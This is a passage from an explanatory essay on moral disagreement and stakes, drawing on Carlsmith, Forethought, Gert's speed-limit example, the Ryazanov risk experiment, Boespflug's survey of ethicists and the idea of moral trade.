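Carlsmith asks why this should apply to AI systems but not to other people. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with complete control of the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. People who think alike can also want incompatible things because they are selfish or put their own families first.

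He treats this as a worry to explore and doesn't claim it is true. He says the argument for fragility isn't conclusive, since it leaves open when and why the correlation breaks down, and he thinks many people would create fairly good futures. People might also come to share similar values if they reflected for long enough, but he regards this as a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

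One reader objected that if sharing the world with people whose values differ from ours were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, which the reader doubted. Another pointed out that people's values can include other people getting what they want. If Ana cares whether Ben's life goes well by his own standards, a future she considers ideal is unlikely to be terrible for him. A third reader gave an example in which even selfish people agree. Everyone wants plenty of food and nobody cares whether anyone else starves, but they would all support an AI that feeds everybody.

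Carlsmith also observes that much of the problem comes from imagining one person with total control. Societies have checks and balances partly so that nobody has to find out what others would do with such power. People who want incompatible futures may therefore agree that no single person should choose one, despite the enormous stakes.

### Agreement on means

Agreement on health, wealth and other goods that serve almost any goal may also give way to conflict as people achieve more. Forethought imagines two groups with different values that each rank improvements to the world. Both rankings might begin with curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but eventually the groups would run out of items they agree on.

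How much this matters depends on how valuable the later items are. Suppose the groups agree on the first five of ten items. If each item is worth half as much as the one before it, the first five account for 97% of the value. If each is worth twice as much as the one before it, the first five account for only 3%. The second pattern is closer to the unbounded views in “No Easy Eutopia”, on which value keeps growing with the resources people put to good use.

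People's values may also have less in common than their present agreement suggests, because people have reasons to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy but came under heavy pressure from the US government to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Another reason for doubt is that most people have done little moral reflection. Forethought compares them to walkers who have gone ten metres from a shared starting point. They are still close together whatever directions they took, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Two walkers whose directions differ by only one degree would by then be about 1.7 miles apart.

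These arguments are mostly about choices people haven't faced yet. Today, preventing a famine or a pandemic is both high-stakes and uncontroversial, because people can pursue hardly any of their goals if they are starving or dead. Agreement on instrumental goods therefore counts against the premise for many present choices, even if it supports the premise for some future ones. Forethought expects advanced AI to help people correct factual mistakes and reasoning errors, which would remove some disagreements, but it doesn't expect most people to end up with the same values.

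### When a higher death toll brings agreement

Gert describes a case in which raising the stakes should make people agree. A country has to choose a speed limit of 100, 110 or 120 kilometres per hour. For simplicity, he assumes that the only drawback of a lower limit is lost freedom and the only drawback of a higher one is extra deaths. He considers four possibilities, in which each increase of 10 kph causes 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 more deaths a year.

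At 10,000 deaths, he expects all informed, rational and impartial people to choose the lowest limit. He doesn't think any number of deaths would be low enough for all of them to choose the highest, because some people say life is infinitely precious. Somewhere in between, they disagree because they weigh lives against freedom differently.

The table below adds invented figures to Gert's four death tolls. In these figures, the median person would accept up to 100 deaths a year for an extra 10 kph, about one person in six would accept more than 1,000, and about one in six would not accept even 10.

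| Extra deaths a year | Share who prefer the lower limit | Pairwise agreement | Stakes for the median person, in lives a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0.73 | 90 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.73 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.96 | 9,900 |

People are most divided at 100 deaths, where the median person thinks the options are equally good. If the four situations were equally common, average agreement would be 0.73. Weighting them by the stakes as the median person sees them would raise the average to 0.94, whereas it should fall if higher stakes bring more disagreement.

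The same can happen with moral prohibitions. *Deontologists* think that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would have better results than the alternatives. *Threshold deontologists* add that such an act becomes permissible when enough is at stake. They might forbid killing one person to save five but allow it to save a million.

If people's thresholds differ, they will disagree most about numbers near the middle of the range. Disagreement will then grow at first as the number of lives at stake increases, and shrink later. But some deontologists are absolutists, who think no number of lives is enough to justify killing one person. If 10% of people are absolutists and everyone else would kill one person to save a billion, pairwise agreement on that choice is 0.82. Agreement could be higher on killing one person to save two, if nearly everyone thinks it wrong.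 Higher stakes can therefore bring either more or less agreement, depending on people's thresholds and the choices they face.

### How evenly the considerations balance

The speed-limit case suggests a rival hypothesis, which is that people disagree when the considerations on each side are about equally strong, however large or small they are. Suppose an option has a benefit *B* and a cost *C*, and each person multiplies the benefit by a personal weight *v*. Someone favours the option if

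*v* × *B* > *C*, which is the same as *v* > *C*/*B*

The share of people in favour therefore depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit. If both grow 1,000-fold, nobody changes their verdict, but the stakes for each person (the difference between *v* × *B* and *C*) also grow 1,000-fold. If large choices are no more evenly balanced than small ones, agreement will be unrelated to stakes.

When everyone thinks the considerations for and against an option nearly balance, disagreements about it also have low stakes compared with the benefits and harms involved. Suppose raising the speed limit would cause 100 more deaths a year. One voter would accept up to 90 deaths in exchange for the benefits and another up to 110, so they disagree, but each thinks the wrong choice would be worse by the equivalent of only 10 lives. If they would accept up to 10 and up to 1,000 instead, the first voter would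 see 90 lives at stake and the second 900.

A dispute can therefore have high stakes only if people's weights differ widely. This seems most likely when people disagree about whom morality protects. Gert notes that some people think the rule against killing gives a fetus no protection, while others think it protects a fetus as fully as it protects the pregnant woman. The main dispute about animals is over causing them pain, and most people think animals have some protection but less than humans. Disputes about abortion and farming are thus better evidence for the premise than disputes about how to balance harms that everyone takes seriously.

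Adding another option can lower the stakes of a dispute even if people remain just as divided. Gert argues that dying patients can already refuse life-prolonging treatment, so legalising assisted suicide would prevent much less suffering than many of its supporters claim. Someone who accepts this may still support legalisation but think less is at stake.

### An experiment with risks of death

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, tested whether people's judgments change when the expected number of deaths stays the same. They recruited 1,019 people online and gave each of them one of eight scenarios. In four of these, a man called Harry can save two people who will otherwise certainly die, but his plan raises the risk of death for a group of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. This adds one expected death,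 half the number of lives the plan saves. Participants rated the plan from −5 (very confident that Harry should not carry it out) to 5 (very confident that he should).

| Bystanders' risk of death | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 25% | 1.55 | 2.54 |
| From 25% to 50% | 1.19 | 2.80 |
| From 50% to 75% | 0.89 | 2.81 |
| From 75% to 100% | −0.55 | 3.29 |

Participants tended to support the plan when it exposed safe people to a risk and to oppose it when it made death certain for people already in danger. The ratings also became more spread out, and in the last version their standard deviation was slightly higher than the 3.16 that an even spread over the eleven points would give. If the ratings followed bell curves, about 73% of participants leaned towards the plan in the first version and 43% in the last, which gives a pairwise agreement of 0.61 in the first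 and 0.51 in the last. These estimates are rough because participants may have clustered at the ends of the scale.

In the other four scenarios, Harry kills one bystander to lower the risk of death for a group of eight by 25 percentage points, which again saves two lives in expectation. Here the starting risk made little difference, and average ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. In later experiments, Ryazanov and colleagues found that the effect for harms grew stronger when people compared the versions side by side. The pattern did not appear when people judged similar gambles with money.

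The results show that changing how a harm comes about can divide people even when expected lives saved and lost stay the same, but not what happens when more lives are at stake. To test that, researchers could ask about killing one person to save five, killing 1,000 to save 5,000, and killing one to save 5,000. If disagreement depends on the balance of considerations, the split should stay the same when both numbers grow, and people should become more willing to kill when only the number saved grows. If large stakes themselves divide people, the split should move closer to 50–50 when both numbers grow.

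### What ethicists agree about

Boespflug's survey gives some evidence from a wider range of questions. He recruited philosophers through two popular philosophy blogs and analysed the answers of 364 who had a doctorate or master's degree in the subject, about nine in ten of whom were ethicists. He got broadly similar results when he repeated the survey with ethicists from a random sample of 28 American universities and colleges, where 48 of the 136 people he invited took part.

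The philosophers split almost evenly between general theories of right action, such as consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They agreed much more about particular issues. Among specialists on punishment who took a side, for example, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal. This fits Alexander's suggestion that people with different theories reach the same verdicts on familiar cases.

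The issues that divided respondents were not obviously the most serious ones. In the second survey, everyone condemned chattel slavery, killing people for their religious beliefs and making children do dangerous work. Opinion was roughly balanced on keeping animals in zoos and bringing back extinct species, but also on the justification of punishment, hiring preferences by race or gender, and abortion late in pregnancy. Boespflug didn't ask how much was at stake, so the comparison is informal, but the results give little support to a general link between stakes and disagreement.

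Abortion shows how misleading one group's answers can be. The table compares the philosophers in the first survey with American adults whom Gallup polled in May 2023. Only Gallup's percentages include people who didn't take a side.

| Stage of pregnancy | Philosophers who think abortion should be legal | American adults who think so |
|---|---|---|
| First trimester | 91% | 69% |
| Second trimester | 82.5% | 37% |
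| Third trimester | 51% | 22% |

Many people think that more is at stake as a fetus develops. On that view, the philosophers disagree more as the stakes rise, since their pairwise agreement falls from 0.84 in the first trimester to 0.71 in the second and 0.50 in the third. If everyone who didn't favour legal abortion opposed it, the public's agreement would instead be highest in the third trimester, at 0.66, compared with 0.57 in the first and 0.53 in the second.

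The hypothesis about even balance can explain both sets of answers. Philosophers are most divided about abortion in the third trimester, and the public is most divided somewhere between the first and second. These may be the stages where members of each group find the arguments on the two sides about equally strong.

A sample of ethicists can't show how far the public agrees, or on which issues. The philosophers were about ten times as likely to be liberal as conservative, and they had spent far longer than most people studying the arguments. The second survey was also small, with 48 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points near an even split, and the people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't.

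Even experts in neighbouring fields can give different answers. Sophie Gibert and her co-authors surveyed 824 American bioethicists, of whom 87% called abortion permissible but only 59% said that clinicians may help patients end their own lives. In Boespflug's first survey, 78% of the philosophers who knew the subject well and took a side accepted physician-assisted dying. Part of the difference may be because he left out people who were unsure or answered “it depends”.

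### Moral trade

When people do disagree about something important, they can sometimes lose less through *moral trade*, an exchange that each side considers an improvement by its own moral standards. Ana, for instance, cared mostly about whether she and Ben ate meat, while Ben cared mostly about whether they told people the truth about ugly haircuts. If they took turns making each kind of choice, Ana would lose 2,600 a year on her scale and Ben would lose 225 on his.

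They could instead agree that Ana decides about all the meals and Ben about all the haircuts. Ana would lose 200 of the 5,200 she thinks is at stake in their disputes, and Ben would lose 50 of his 450, so Ana would keep about 96% and Ben about 89%. Each compares the two arrangements only by their own standards, so they don't need a common scale to see that they both gain.

Moral trade works best when people care most about different things, but it can also work when they want to use the same resources for different purposes. Suppose two groups divide the reachable galaxies equally, and neither minds what the other does with its share. If value grows in proportion to resources, each group gets half of what it could achieve with everything. If value grows with the square root of resources, each gets 71%. Both could do better by sharing all the galaxies and designing a future that serves both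 purposes, for example one that achieves 90% of what each group wants from every galaxy.

If few possible futures are near-ideal, Forethought considers some form of trade or compromise the most likely way to reach one, but only under the right conditions. Dividing resources works badly if people hate what others do with their share. If one group thinks another's use of a galaxy is exactly as bad as its own use is good, an equal division is worth nothing to the first group. The groups also have to make a deal before either does something irreversible.

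Trade is difficult when both sides care most about the same choice. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in January 2026, 60% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, while 38% wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases. A time limit might satisfy many of them. But most abortions happen early in pregnancy, so someone who thinks life has full moral value from conception would still see most of the harm continue. Such a person may also refuse on principle to accept some killings in return for preventing others.

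Bargaining protects only those who have something to offer or whom someone else is willing to protect. As Forethought notes, chickens can't protest or go on strike. Carlsmith similarly thinks it would be unsurprising if people fared badly when sharing the world with far more powerful agents who don't care about them. Even between equals, a deal may fail if neither side can check that the other is keeping it. Trade can also encourage threats, since someone who knows that Ana would pay a lot to prevent animal suffering could open a factory farm just to make her pay to close it.
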